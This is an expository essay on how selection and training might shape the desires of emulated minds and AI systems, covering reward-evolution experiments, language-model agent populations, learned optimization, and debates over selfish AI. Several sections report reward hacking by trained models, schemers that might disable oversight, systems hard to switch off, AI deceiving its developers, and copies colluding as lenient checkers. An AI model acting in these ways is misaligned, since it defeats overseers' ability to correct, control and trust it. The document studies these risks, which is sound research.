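The economist Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, asks why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. If they did, Hanson's comparisons with ordinary workers would be misleading. Caplan (2016) also predicts that most emulated minds would effectively be slaves. He thinks few people would sympathise with them, and humans would at first control whom to copy and how the copies live. An owner could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see how much they achieved,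 and punish any later copy that achieved less.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. He thinks the best comparison is with the few hundred most productive people alive today, and they are not motivated by threats of pain. Caplan objects that this evidence comes from workers who can quit, and points out that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked effectively in fear of execution. Neither argument settles the matter, because studies of free workers can't show how well threats work on captives, and the scientists may have had other reasons to work hard.

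Speed would also make slaves hard to supervise, as Peter McCluskey notes in a comment on Caplan's post. If an owner checks once a day on a mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as his own, the mind experiences almost three years between checks. McCluskey compares such workers to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries, and expects the winning firms to be those that give their managers more freedom.

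Hanson adds in *The Age of Em* that low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves. If a copy produces 102 units and costs 100 to run, its owner gains only 2. But this narrow margin makes small differences in temperament important. If docility raised output by even 5 per cent, docile minds would displace the rest, and they would disappear if it lowered output by as much.

The first people scanned might have some protection. Hanson, in *Caplan Debate Status*, points out that early scans would destroy the brain. The first people scanned would be volunteers who expected decent treatment, unless someone killed people in order to scan them. This would protect later copies only if the volunteers could enforce the terms they had agreed to.

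The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander fears that engineers would quickly remove sexual desire and stray thoughts, leaving minds that want only to work. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that such traits are often useful. Breaks make people more productive, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love helps sustain working relationships. He may be right about present brains, but employers could compare the output of copies with and without each trait. A trait that is useful only because the rest of the brain depends on it might therefore not last once engineers learned to make several changes together.

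### When copies diverge and compete

Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubts that the benefits of shared values would outweigh the drawbacks for large groups. Copies that learn different jobs become different people, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. If a clan keeps replacing them with one standard copy, it loses their skills along with their changed values. He thinks contracts could provide most of the benefits of shared values. Before splitting into copies, a mind could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its computer.

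When copies compete, even slight divergence between them matters. In the earlier model of rivalry between relatives, if the index of assortment is exactly 1, selection favours helping whenever the recipient gains more than the helper gives up, unless every unit one copy gains takes a full unit from the other. Suppose experience reduces the index to 0.9, and the copies want nearly the same jobs, so that each unit one gains takes 0.95 from the other. Selection then opposes giving up 1 unit to bring another copy 4.

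A reader's comment on Hanson's blog describes how one disloyal copy could undo a clan's wage agreement. If the clan demanded a wage of 120 when running a copy cost 100, a copy facing deletion might accept 110 and let its employer copy it. If its numbers doubled every day, there would be a million copies in 20 days, and the clan would lose its profit. Shulman's superorganism is supposed to prevent this by deleting members before their loyalties change, but the agreement could still collapse if a single copy escaped.

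### Owners and laws

Selection favours traits that lead whoever controls copying to make more copies. Loyalty to the clan spreads if clans decide which members to copy, but if human owners decide, loyalty to the owner spreads, and owners may delete minds that help fellow copies resist. A forecaster therefore needs to know who controls copying as well as which minds are most productive.

Laws could change the result by limiting copying or protecting copies from deletion. Hanson thinks that limits on copying would need strong global coordination and intrusive surveillance. Shulman adds that countries with strict rules might fall behind. If two countries' economies started out equal, and one doubled every month while the other doubled every two months, the first would be 64 times as large after a year.

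Shulman also thinks superorganisms could make such laws easier to enforce. Rival powers could send joint teams of inspectors, each copied from a mind its own side trusted. They could regularly reset the inspectors to a saved state so that they stayed loyal and carried no secrets home. With enough copies, a government could assign one inspector to every resident. He notes that the government could use them to uphold a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent.

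## Evolving motives in artificial agents

Researchers have run selection experiments on simple artificial agents for more than thirty years, though nobody can yet run them on emulated minds. Because researchers design the agents' environment, they know the ancestral conditions and can rerun evolution with one condition changed.

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes an early experiment on whether organisms could learn if natural selection were their only feedback. The simulated organisms lived on a grid with plants to eat and carnivores to avoid. Each inherited two small neural networks. One chose the organism's moves and changed as the organism learned. The other rated the situations the organism encountered, and these ratings guided its learning. Selection could therefore change both an organism's initial behavior and what it treated as good.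 Learning and evolution together produced lasting populations more successfully than either did alone.

### Searching for the best reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its reward function plays the part of an animal's inborn likes and dislikes. Programmers usually write this function by hand, but Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, searched for the one that would give a learner the highest fitness. The search has five steps:

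1. Pick a reward function from a list of candidates.
2. Draw an environment at random and place in it a learner that has this reward function and no experience.
3. Let it learn for a whole lifetime, then count its fitness, for example the number of meals it ate.
4. Repeat this in many environments and average the results.
5. Do the same for every candidate, and keep the one with the highest average.

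Food has the same value in every environment, so the search can build that value into the reward function each learner starts with. The location of the food varies between environments, so each learner has to discover it.

In the first experiment, a learner lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a unit of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness, but a thirsty learner could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave a reward of −0.05 when the learner was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so it penalised thirst directly. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. Learners penalised too heavily for thirst kept drinking and ate too little.

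A second experiment produced something like play. Two boxes held food, which escaped unless the learner ate it immediately after opening the box. Singh, Lewis and colleagues report in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010) that the best of 54,000 reward functions gave 0.3 or 0.7 for eating, depending on whether the other box was open, and 0.1 or 0.2 just for opening a box. In another version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps. Learners with the best reward function for that version opened boxes anyway and were ready to eat the food when it appeared, while learners rewarded only for eating still had to find out what the boxes were for.

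### Why the best reward differs from fitness

The candidate rewards include fitness itself, so the best one can never do worse than fitness on average. It does better when the learner has limitations that a different reward can compensate for.

One limitation is the learners' lack of experience. They start by valuing every action at about zero. If each hungry step scores −0.01, the actions they have tried soon look slightly worse than untried ones, so they explore. If hungry steps score zero, a learner that has never eaten has no reason to try anything new. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is why rewards that were positive for eating and zero for everything else did so badly.

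A short life also limits learning. A learner with unlimited time, an unchanging environment and a reliable way of learning could work out everything that leads to food, and a reward for eating would be enough. This agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels's result for agents that fully understand their world.

The largest difference came from a learner with a poor memory. It searched three dead-end corridors for a worm that it could see only when it reached the right end. After it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The learner planned from its experience, but it did not remember which corridors it had just checked, so it kept expecting food where it had found food before. Over 10,000 steps, Singh and colleagues found the following:

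| What the learner was rewarded for | Worms eaten, on average |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so that it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, and actions it had not taken recently | 408.7 |

The learner rewarded only for fitness got stuck and did far worse than one rewarded for nothing. The best reward function weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating. A learner that remembered where it had looked could have eaten roughly 1,150 worms, so curiosity made up for only part of the bad memory. Unlike a beginner's exploration, this curiosity had to last for life because the worm kept moving.

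The best goal to give a limited agent may therefore differ from the designer's own goal. For this reason, *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* by Sorg, Singh and Lewis treats the choice of an agent's rewards as a separate problem.

The experiments find the best desire on a list but do not show that a population would evolve it. In the first two, Singh and colleagues tried every candidate, without inheritance or mutation. Only a narrow range of thirst penalties helped. An exhaustive search will find such a range, but selection could get stuck before reaching it, as Schulz warned.

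### Regret, fairness and group rewards

When agents affect one another, the best motive for each also depends on what the others want. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) extended the search for good rewards to teams that share a goal. Other researchers have studied agents whose interests conflict.

*Smart Transformations* (Galeazzi and Franke, 2015) compared preferences across thousands of randomly generated games for two players with two options each. Some players wanted their own payoff, some the total payoff, and some to be ahead of the other player. Others wanted to minimise regret, the gap between what they got and the most they could have got given what the other player did.

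Suppose two players earn 10 each if both choose A. A player who chooses A alone earns 1, and a player who chooses B earns 2 whatever the other does. A cautious player who wants payoff chooses B, because the worst payoff from B is 2 and the worst from A is 1. A cautious player who wants to avoid regret chooses A, because the most regret A can bring is 1, compared with 8 for B. Two players who avoid regret therefore earn 10 each, while two who want payoff earn 2 each.

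When all players were cautious in this way, minimising regret was the only stable preference. Players with this preference averaged 6.63 points with one another, and a rare mutant who wanted payoff averaged 6.46 against them. The result depends on caution, because if players assign probabilities to what the other will do, minimising expected regret leads to the same choices as maximising expected payoff. When only 1 per cent of players' choices were cautious, the advantage of minimising regret fell to about 0.001 points per game, which could easily be too small to matter in a real population.

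Selection can also act on how agents learn. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs of agents that played a game repeatedly and revised their strategies by trying small random changes. Selfish learners kept a change if it raised their own payoff. The rival learners kept a change if it raised the pair's total payoff. When the two players' payoffs were far apart, however, the rival learners usually put reducing the gap first.

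In one of the games, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. Only about 6 per cent of pairs of selfish learners learned to cooperate fully, and the great majority learned to defect. When one of the two players used the rival rule instead, most pairs cooperated. The player using the rival rule starts to cooperate occasionally, then learns to do so mainly in response to cooperation. If, for example, it cooperates 70 per cent of the time after the selfish player cooperates and 10 per cent of the time after the selfish player defects, then cooperating gains the selfish player an average of (0.7 − 0.1) × 2 = 1.2 in return. This is more than the 1 it gives up, so a selfish learner will learn to cooperate.

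McAvoy and colleagues then let the two rules compete, with the more successful one spreading. Selfish learning won if players had fewer than about 20 chances to revise their strategies. After about 60 chances, the rival rule could start as a small minority and take over. Selfish learning could survive in games where two selfish learners reached the highest total payoff, even if they divided it unfairly.

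This result is consistent with the theorem that self-interest is stable when motives are hidden and strangers meet at random. The theorem assumes that residents treat a rare mutant as they treat one another, whereas in these simulations each learner adapts to its own partner over a long relationship. An unselfish rule can therefore change how a selfish partner behaves.

The simulation compares selfish learning with only one rule, which McAvoy and colleagues designed. Rules based only on the total payoff or only on fairness did worse against selfish learners, and some untested rule might beat both selfish learning and the designed rule. They also reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against computer programs. Against either of two programs, people would have earned the most by cooperating every time. Their cooperation rose from 31 to 85 per cent against a generous program,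 but only reached 33 per cent against one designed to always get the larger share. A concern for fairness would explain this difference, but purely selfish learning would not.

In 2019 Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind evolved the rewards that artificial agents learn from. In one of their games, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, but cleaning earns no reward. Each agent had one neural network that learned how to act and another that turned information about everyone's rewards into an internal reward. The second network evolved across generations. When agents met at random and each carried its own reward network, evolution did little to increase cooperation. Groups did much better when cooperative agents played together, or when all members of a group shared a reward network that was selected for the group's results. Sharing a network gives every member the same motive, which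 is equivalent to an assortment index of 1.

### Populations of language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can simulate agents that talk, remember and reason about one another. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) put such agents in a simulated hunter-gatherer society, where they could gather plants, hunt together, share food, talk, rob, fight and reproduce. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini generated every agent's reasoning.

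Each agent's prompt assigned it one of four moral types. Universal agents cared about everyone, reciprocal agents cared about those who showed similar concern, and kin-focused agents cared about their families. Selfish agents had offspring but did not look after them. Every child inherited its parent's type without mutation. All agents ran on the same underlying model, so the only heritable difference between them was the description of their type in the prompt. Every prompt also included an instruction to value survival and reproduction, so unlike the agents in most formal models, these agents were meant to want fitness itself.

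Each run began with two agents of each type. Zhou and colleagues counted the runs in which a type still had living members after 80 steps:

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

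Overall, the universal type survived in 12 of the 20 runs and the selfish type in 4. Zhou and colleagues argue that universal agents succeeded when types were hidden because it was difficult to judge others. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and refused to work with them, while universal agents helped everyone and quickly gained a good reputation. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes attacked one another because each expected no help from the other.

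These explanations are plausible, but the numbers are too small to establish most of them. The universal type survived in 8 of the 12 runs in the first and last rows, including all four runs with hidden types. If hiding the types made no difference, those 8 would still include all four hidden-type runs about one time in seven. A type with two founders can also die out by chance. Zhou and colleagues say that universal agents lead when there is less time to talk, but reciprocal agents are ahead in their counts. In the baseline, the selfish type survived as often as the reciprocal type.

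The last row also does not test the theorem about hidden motives, because the agents' motives were fairly easy to infer even though the experimenters hid the labels. The agents lived in a small group, knew their relatives and remembered what others had done, so selfish agents soon revealed themselves by their aggression. The results also depend on how GPT-5-mini portrays a selfish or generous person. The kin-focused type also did best in baseline runs with two other models, but models trained on much the same human writing may share the same stereotypes.

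In other experiments, agents pass on strategies. In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a game in which players could give resources to others, who received more than the giver lost. The more successful half of each generation survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up with the highest scores, followed by those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. The agents inherited written advice, as people inherit parts of a culture, while the model stayed the same. Selection could therefore change what agents did without changing any motive built into the model.

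In 2025 Richard Willis and colleagues asked language models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then simulated selection among them. The relative success of aggression and cooperation depended on which model wrote the strategies. Forecasting populations of such agents therefore requires considering which strategies the underlying model tends to produce, as well as which ones score highest.

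### Installing a motive by training

Researchers can also change the model itself through fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts the model's weights, so its effects remain when the prompt changes. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned a small model with different rewards in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One version was rewarded with its own points and another with the total for both players. A third lost reward if it defected against a player who had just cooperated. The game gave each player 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. If the reward is the total for both players, cooperating always earns more than defecting, with 6 instead of 4 against a cooperator and 4 instead of 2 against a defector.

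Although the models were instructed in the main training prompt to score as many points as possible, they learned strategies that fitted the moral rewards. Some of these strategies carried over to other games. Moral rewards could also undo a selfish strategy a model had learned earlier.

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026, a revision of a 2025 paper), Lu, Dhanda and colleagues took the motives directly from economic theory. They calculated the best strategies for a materially self-interested player and for one with Kantian concern, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of each. They used the same three kinds of game that van Leeuwen and Alger used with people. Before fine-tuning, the model cooperated too much and responded too little to changes in payoffs. Afterwards, each version behaved more consistently with its intended preference.

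Lu and colleagues chose these preferences, so their study shows that people can build agents with Kantian concern, but not that selection would produce it. Experimenters could test whether it would by fine-tuning models with different Kantian weights, letting them play for material payoffs, and making more copies of those that earned the most. They could also vary how often copies of the same model played each other. Alger and Weibull's theorem predicts that the surviving weight should rise with the index of assortment.

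Lu and colleagues tested whether the installed preferences carried over to new situations. When they asked about self-driving cars, both versions favoured saving the larger number of people. But the self-interested version, unlike the Kantian one, became less willing to buy such a car when its own family would be at risk.

The models also set prices for two competing firms. When the prompt emphasised competition, the self-interested version charged the price that standard theory predicts for competing firms, and the Kantian version charged much less. When the prompt encouraged collusion, both charged more than the competitive price, but the Kantian version again charged less than the self-interested one.

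If only the firms' profits count, Kantian concern leads firms to charge more than self-interested firms would, though lower prices may be good for customers. Suppose a firm charging p sells 12 − 2p + q units when its rival charges q, and production costs nothing. Two self-interested firms will each charge 4 and earn 32, although each would earn 36 if both charged 6. Two firms with a Kantian weight of ½ will each charge 4.8 and earn about 34.6.

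The fine-tuned model may have given weight to customers' interests or learned a general association between morality and low prices. Either way, examples from two-player games did not determine whose interests it would consider when its choices also affected people outside the game.

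## Judging whether training gives AI systems evolved desires

Lu and colleagues chose the preferences they wanted a model to have, then trained it on examples. Most developers instead train a model to score well on many tasks, and it may acquire motives that nobody chose. Two selection processes could shape those motives, and people who write about "evolving" AI often treat the two processes as one.

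Two processes shape AI systems. The first is training, which adjusts a single system. The system's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. After a program or a person scores one of its attempts at a task, the training procedure changes the weights a little to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The second is competition, in which developers and customers copy some finished systems, imitate others and drop the rest.

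| | Human evolution | Training | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes | The model's attempts, and the internal processes behind them | Finished models and products |
| What passes on | Genes, which build a brain that then learns | The adjusted weights | Weights, code, data and methods, including ideas taken from rivals |
| What counts as success | Surviving descendants | The developer's score | Continued use, sales and imitation |

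Training can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally, just as selection can favour only mutants that appear. Suppose a model tries a certain trick once in 10,000 attempts on average. In 1,000 attempts, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the trick appears. In 100,000 attempts it almost certainly will, and if it scores well, training will make it more common.

The two processes can also favour different traits. Flattering answers may get high scores from the people who rate them, but drive away customers who lose money by acting on them. Anyone who claims that selection will give AI systems a particular desire therefore has to say which process they mean.

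### The argument from human evolution

Selection rewarded reproduction, but most people do not want descendants as such, and many use contraception. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, used this example to explain how a trained system might come to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

In one of their examples, an agent learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so the agent may come to want doors or to want red things, and it will score equally well in training either way. If it then enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that wants red things will navigate just as skilfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

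Substitute goals of this kind can also save effort. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, but a child who feels pain can skip that calculation. This is close to the economists' explanation of why people want food and not just offspring. But Samuelson and Swinkels's result implies a limit, since an agent that fully understood its circumstances would do best without substitutes. Early humans knew nothing about genes, whereas a language model may have read a lot about how developers train and score models. The better a model understands its training, the less it needs substitutes, and the more likely training is to favour a desire for the score itself.

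The evolutionary argument is central to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of their examples is artificial sweetener. An observer who knew only that selection had rewarded eating energy-rich food would hardly have predicted that people would make sweet substances with almost no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers cannot foresee what a trained system will want once it has new options, and they expect a system much more capable than people to want things that would be fatal to us.

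Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison between evolution and AI training an evocative analogy and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. Human evolution is a single case, so it can show that selection sometimes produces a mind with goals of its own, but not how often this happens.

### What genes adjust and what training adjusts

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, or more than 30,000 for every letter. Genes therefore can't specify the connections one by one. They set up a brain that learns, along with some likes and dislikes to guide it. Training an AI model changes its connections directly. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the researcher Steven Byrnes argued that evolution is more like a search for a good learning program, as in the experiments that evolve rewards,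 and that training a single model is more like what one person learns in a lifetime.

Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that training shapes a model more directly than evolution shaped people. Selection acts on a lineage once per generation, and only through who leaves descendants, whereas training responds to particular acts soon after the model performs them. A parent who could adjust a child's brain after every lie would have far more influence over the child's character than one who could only choose its genes. Pope also questions what contraception shows. The people who use it learned in modern conditions from the start, so they resemble a new model trained on new data more than an old model in an unfamiliar setting.

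These replies seriously weaken the analogy, but they do not solve the problem of the red doors. Hubinger and colleagues describe a lamp that comes on only when someone presses a button, after a ten-second delay. A system that wants to press the button and a system that wants the lamp on will behave identically. A trainer who scores whether the lamp comes on could correct either system a million times without changing which of the two it wants. Frequent correction removes bad behaviour that occurs in training, but it does not affect a motive that never causes bad behaviour there.

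Comparing training to learning within a single lifetime is not especially reassuring either. Reward signals in the brain shape what people want, but people do not simply want those signals. For example, someone who knows a drug would bring intense pleasure may refuse to try it. Byrnes, who prefers this comparison, still expects a badly chosen reward function to give a brain-like AI dangerous motives.

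Another difference may make training less likely than evolution to produce a goal-directed mind at all. Genes have little space in which to describe a brain, so evolution is under pressure to find compact designs, and a general ability to pursue goals is a compact way of handling many situations. Training sets the weights directly, so Hubinger and colleagues infer that it lacks this particular pressure and might be more likely to produce a large collection of separate habits.

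### Motives that earn the same score

In late 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a method for predicting which motivations training gives an AI system, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They explain a model's behaviour in terms of *cognitive patterns*, internal processes that lead it to choose some actions over others. They then ask which patterns cause the actions that training rewards, because those patterns gain influence during training and so are more likely to drive the model's behaviour when people use it.

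A follow-up by one of them, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes several motives that would do equally well:

- A *fitness-seeker* wants a high score, or influence after training, for its own sake.
- A *schemer* has some other long-term goal and scores well so that it will be in a position to pursue it.
- A *kludge* is a bundle of narrower wants that happen to score well, such as flattering users or writing programs to fit the tests that will check them.

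A schemer, a fitness-seeker and a kludge would all cheat in training if cheating scored best. Their behavior would differ only once people put the model to use. A schemer might disable oversight if doing so would bring it lasting power. A capable fitness-seeker might invent new ways to secure a high score. A kludge would probably not pursue any unfamiliar strategy competently, because training has fitted its desires to familiar tasks.

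Theorists of evolved preferences set this difficulty aside by testing a preference only against rivals that produce different behavior. A developer can't do that, because the rivals that matter are the ones that produce the same behavior in training.

When motives score equally well, other factors determine which one the model acquires. Mallen and Shlegeris point to the biases of the training procedure, which may favor motives that are simple or need little computation. What the model learned earlier from human writing also matters, as do the changes developers make when they notice something wrong.

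These influences matter most when the motives earn the same score. Suppose the starting odds are 90 to 9 to 1 for a kludge, a fitness-seeker and a schemer. If all three do equally well, the odds stay the same. But if the kludge does 1 per cent worse in each of 1,000 rounds of selection, its weight falls from 90 to about 0.004, leaving the fitness-seeker with a 90 per cent chance and the schemer with 10. This calculation assumes the kludge stays fixed. In practice, training might add a new habit for every failure, and then the kludge would keep up.

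The follow-up concedes that the method leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of AI motives. A system that thinks about its conflicting wants may revise them. The method also leaves out culture, although much of what people want comes from culture rather than ancestral selection. The follow-up predicts that AI motives will keep changing after training as systems gain better memories and ways to communicate with one another.

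### Evidence from trained models

Some trained models pursue high scores in ways nobody intended. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30 per cent of its runs on one set of research tasks, but in fewer than 1 per cent on a much larger set of software tasks. METR suggested that the model cheated more on the research tasks because it could read the whole scoring program. The model could want a high score and take the easiest route to it, or seeing the scoring code could trigger a habit of cheating.

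An experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, published in November 2025, comes closer to separating the possibilities. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tests where the cheating worked. It learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the tests. In about 12 per cent of trials it tried to sabotage software meant to detect cheating. Other versions, told during training that cheating was acceptable, cheated just as readily but misbehaved much less elsewhere.

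Versions of the model with the same scored behaviour therefore acted differently outside training, as Mallen and Shlegeris's account implies they can. They seem to have learned different things depending on what cheating meant in context, which the score did not measure. The experimenters had taught the model how to cheat, though, so their result does not show how often ordinary training would lead to this.

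In August 2026 METR concluded that OpenAI agents involved in a serious security incident seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how their evaluation was scored. This is evidence that the agents were interested in the scorer, but it is not evidence about whether they wanted a high score for its own sake.

Whether training gives AI systems evolved desires affects what developers should do. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares some unintended wants with hunger. Selection made people care a great deal about food, but hunger is now fairly easy to satisfy. On this view, such a want is dangerous mainly when a system can best satisfy it by bypassing its developers, so developers should satisfy it themselves. If a model wants a high mark, they could give it one. This would work for a want that has a limit, but a schemer would still want power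 after getting the mark.

### Competition between AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) considers how natural selection acts once there are many AI systems. It uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for such selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three because developers build different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy the most successful.

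Hendrycks then argues that selection will favour selfish systems. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is useful. Systems that are harder to switch off will last longer. Competition will also push companies to hand more decisions to AI, since companies that keep people in charge will be slower.

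He doubts that the usual sources of cooperation will protect people. An AI has reason to return favours only while people can do something useful for it. Kin selection would lead AI systems to favour one another, because they have more in common with each other than with us. (Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule backwards here. Selection favours help when the ratio of cost to benefit is less than relatedness, not greater.)

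The point about kin needs correcting because, in the theory of assortment, relatedness depends on the chance that two systems share the particular trait under selection, not on their overall similarity. Two models from rival companies may have nearly the same design, yet only one may have a new tendency to help other AIs. Hamilton's rule therefore gives a reason to expect favouritism between copies of one model, but not solidarity among AI systems in general.

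Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly, to describe behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system has any intentions. An AI that takes over someone's job can be selfish in this sense while wanting only to help its user. As with evolutionarily stable strategies, we cannot infer the desire behind a behaviour from the fact that the behaviour spreads.

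Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this predicts selfishness. Dogs meet the conditions too, and many breeds are meek and obedient because people chose which dogs would reproduce. In their terms, AI systems are still domesticated. Developers make large, planned changes instead of waiting for small random ones, and they borrow ideas from rival systems, so lines of descent become tangled. Domestication does not guarantee safety, because the outcome depends on what the breeders want. People also breed fighting dogs, and armies may want lethal machines.

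The spread of rule-bending among AI systems depends on how many rule-benders developers catch. Suppose one system in ten bends rules when it can, and that this makes rule-benders' numbers grow 5 per cent faster each quarter than those of other systems. Rule-benders would make up half the population after 45 quarters, or about eleven years. If developers found and withdrew more than 4.8 per cent of the rule-benders each quarter, their share would shrink instead. If they learned to hide and developers caught only 1 per cent each quarter, rule-benders would reach half after about 57 quarters.

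Boudry and Friederich respond to the worry that AI systems could deceive their breeders. They argue that a system would already have to be selfish to deceive for selfish reasons, so deception cannot explain how selfishness began. This is a fair objection to an argument that relies on competition alone, but training might produce the first schemer, and competition could then spread it. Hanson's essay *On Evolved Values* suggests a further difficulty for breeders. If a government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who gain influence over the government. Similarly, an AI system could succeed by changing what its developers want.

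Both sides agree about what would happen if AI systems began to copy themselves without human control. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and think it could be a grave danger. They add that intelligent systems might plan their own development, in which case selection would still not be blind. They leave aside the separate argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gain resources. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry also rejects that argument, because it depends on contested assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation.

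The dispute moved to the journal *PNAS* in 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry objected that they overstate how close we are to a dangerous form of evolution. They answered in *Reply to Boudry* that uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective precautions against serious or irreversible harm. This argument supports acting early but doesn't help predict what evolving systems would want. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable signs that a system has become able to evolve, and for assessments that cover everything surrounding a model as well as the model itself. The calculation above suggests measuring how much faster the unwanted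 variants spread and what share of them people remove.

### Preferences that developers choose

If people remain the breeders, they have to decide what to breed for. In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2019) points out that economists can take an agent's preferences as given, but the designers of an AI system must decide what its goals are, where one agent ends and the next begins, and what each agent remembers.

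Even a designer who only wants to follow public opinion will run into trouble. Suppose three people judge the relative value of outcomes A, B and C:

| | Value of A in units of B | Value of B in units of C | Value of A in units of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third person | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Middle answer | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Although each person's answers are consistent, in the median answers A equals B and B equals C, yet A is worth twice as much as C. Conitzer therefore treats choosing an AI's goals as a problem for social choice theory.

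Customers also limit the designer's choice. Conitzer cites Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who argued in 2016 that people would be unlikely to buy self-driving cars that did not put their occupants first. Suppose an impartial car prevents 90 per cent of the deaths an ordinary car would cause, but only a fifth of drivers will buy one, while a car that favours its occupants prevents 80 per cent and three-fifths will buy it. The impartial car then prevents 18 per cent of all deaths, compared with 48 per cent for the partial one. A designer who cares equally about everyone might therefore build the partial car, much as an owner may gain by hiring a manager whose goals differ from the owner's.

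Developers who leave preferences to general training may get a model with less coherent preferences than either car. Before Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, it charged close to monopoly prices when its prompt encouraged collusion. In the car dilemmas, the same model consistently put other people ahead of itself, which Lu and colleagues think may come from training it to be helpful and harmless. No simple utility function fits both behaviours very naturally, and someone who had seen only one would have predicted the other badly.

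### Copies, shared failures and readable motives

The theorems about evolved preferences assume many separate individuals, each with its own inherited type. A language model fits this description poorly, because one set of weights may run in millions of conversations at once.

In Conitzer's example, two self-driving cars of the same make meet on the road and face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each can drive aggressively or hold back. Since they run the same program, they will do the same thing. Suppose a maker must choose one policy for its whole fleet, and all other makes are aggressive. With the payoffs used earlier, holding back earns 2 against the maker's own cars and 0 against others, while aggression always earns 1. The maker's customers therefore gain from a fleet that holds back only if more than half the cars they meet are of the same make. If cars could recognise their own make,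 they could hold back with each other whatever their share of the cars on the road.

When a developer changes a model's weights, every copy changes in the same way, so the index of assortment between copies is 1 for any trait in the weights. For a trait that comes from one copy's instructions or notes, the index may be close to 0, as with a single resentful copy of an emulated mind. But Alger and Weibull's theorem predicts Kantian concern only if success depends on how the copies treat each other. For example, it doesn't predict such concern in a model that trains alone on school mathematics, because being kind to its copies doesn't raise its score.

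When copies do share a score, they may learn to cooperate in ways that people don't want. Suppose one copy writes a program and another checks it. Both score 1 if the checker approves the program and people then accept it, and 0 otherwise. If people catch only 10 per cent of the flawed programs that the checker approves, approving a flawed program scores 0.9 on average, while rejecting it scores 0. Training would then favour a lenient checker, even if it cared nothing for the other copy.

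Identical copies also make the same mistakes. Three checkers that each miss 10 per cent of flaws will all miss the same flaw one time in 1,000 if they are independent, but may do so one time in ten if they are identical. Hendrycks calls it an iron law that a group of AI systems is more accurate than a single one, but the advantage depends on their errors being at least partly independent.

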